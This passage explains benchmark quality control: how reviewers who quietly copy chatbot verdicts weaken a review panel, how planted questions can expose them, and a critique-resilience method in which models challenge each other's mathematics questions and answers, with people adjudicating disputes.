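Even a panel of people may not provide independent opinions, because a reviewer in a hurry can paste the question into a chatbot and submit its verdict. If all three members use the same chatbot, the organiser is paying three people for what is effectively one opinion.

Suppose the chatbot and an unaided reviewer each miss 30% of flaws, independently of each other. The table shows how many flaws a panel of three lets through if some reviewers copy the chatbot.

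| Chance that each reviewer copies | Majority rule | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 3% |
| 40% | 25% | 6% |
| 70% | 28% | 15% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

The voting records won't show the problem, and undisclosed use is hard to count because reviewers who hide it are unlikely to admit it in a survey.

To help detect reviewers who copy a chatbot, the organiser can run popular chatbots on questions with known flaws and plant some of the questions whose flaws the chatbots miss. If reviewers normally catch 70% of these flaws, an honest reviewer has about a 0.1% chance of catching fewer than 8 out of 20. A reviewer who scores that low may be copying a chatbot or may have stopped reading.

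A reviewer who pastes a question into a public chatbot can leak the test, because the question goes to the company that runs the chatbot, which may be the company whose model the question is meant to test. An organiser who wants a model's opinion can instead run the model once in a secure system and count its verdict as one vote.

Open use of AI is less of a problem. The model can list possible faults with a short reason for each, as o1 did for GSM8K, and a reviewer can check the reasons. The reviewer should vote before seeing this list, just as they should answer the question before seeing the answer key. They also have to read the questions the model didn't flag, or every flaw it misses will stay in the test.

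### Questions too hard to check whole

Some answers are too hard for anyone on the panel to check from start to finish. A reviewer may be unable to verify a 50-page proof in the time available, but can often check whether one particular step is wrong. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing method based on this difference. In this method, an answer is critique-resilient if other models have tried to find fault with it and no objection has held up.

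1. A model writes a question and its own answer.
2. Every other model looks for a fault. It can claim that the answer is wrong, that the question is ambiguous or contradictory, or that the answer leaves out steps needed to check it. Each claim must come with specific evidence, such as a counterexample or two incompatible readings of the question.
3. The objecting model and the author can debate the claim for up to five turns each. The models not involved then vote on it. A unanimous verdict stands, and otherwise a person decides, looking only at the claim, the evidence and the debate.
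4. A single upheld objection removes the question. If the question survives, the other models answer it, and its author looks for faults in their answers under the same rules.

For the oganesson question, a model might generate the objection that "noble gas" could mean either any element in one column of the periodic table or only an element that is actually a gas, and that the two readings lead to different answers. A person could check this objection without knowing which noble gas is the rarest.

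Marro and colleagues tried the method on mathematics. Eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas, for a total of 352 questions, and the other models gave 2,464 answers. The people who settled disputes had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including language models, and could skip questions outside their competence. If someone was unsure, a second person reviewed the decision, and a third broke any tie. The work took about 90 hours, or 15 minutes per question.

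The resulting ranking was similar to the models' rankings on three mathematics competitions (correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). When the researchers replaced the human adjudicators with a single model, even the weak GPT-3.5, the ranking hardly changed. This suggests that judging a narrow claim takes much less skill than answering the question, although a ranking can stay the same even when some individual verdicts are wrong.

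An answer can survive because nobody found its mistake. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, and it judged that the answers in 160 pairs (4.2%) contradicted each other. If it was right, at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 0.4% or less between the strongest models, which Marro and colleagues take as a sign that fewer errors will go unnoticed as models improve. But this comparison can't detect mistakes that models share, because those don't produce contradictions.

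Unanimous votes have the same weakness, because a claim that every judging model gets wrong never reaches a person. An organiser could have people check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts to estimate how often the models are all wrong.

The method also works only where specific evidence can show that something is wrong. It suits mathematics and programming well, but a counterexample can't settle whether a joke is cruel. A question about making a toxin could pass this review if it were accurate and clearly worded, so safety still needs a separate review.
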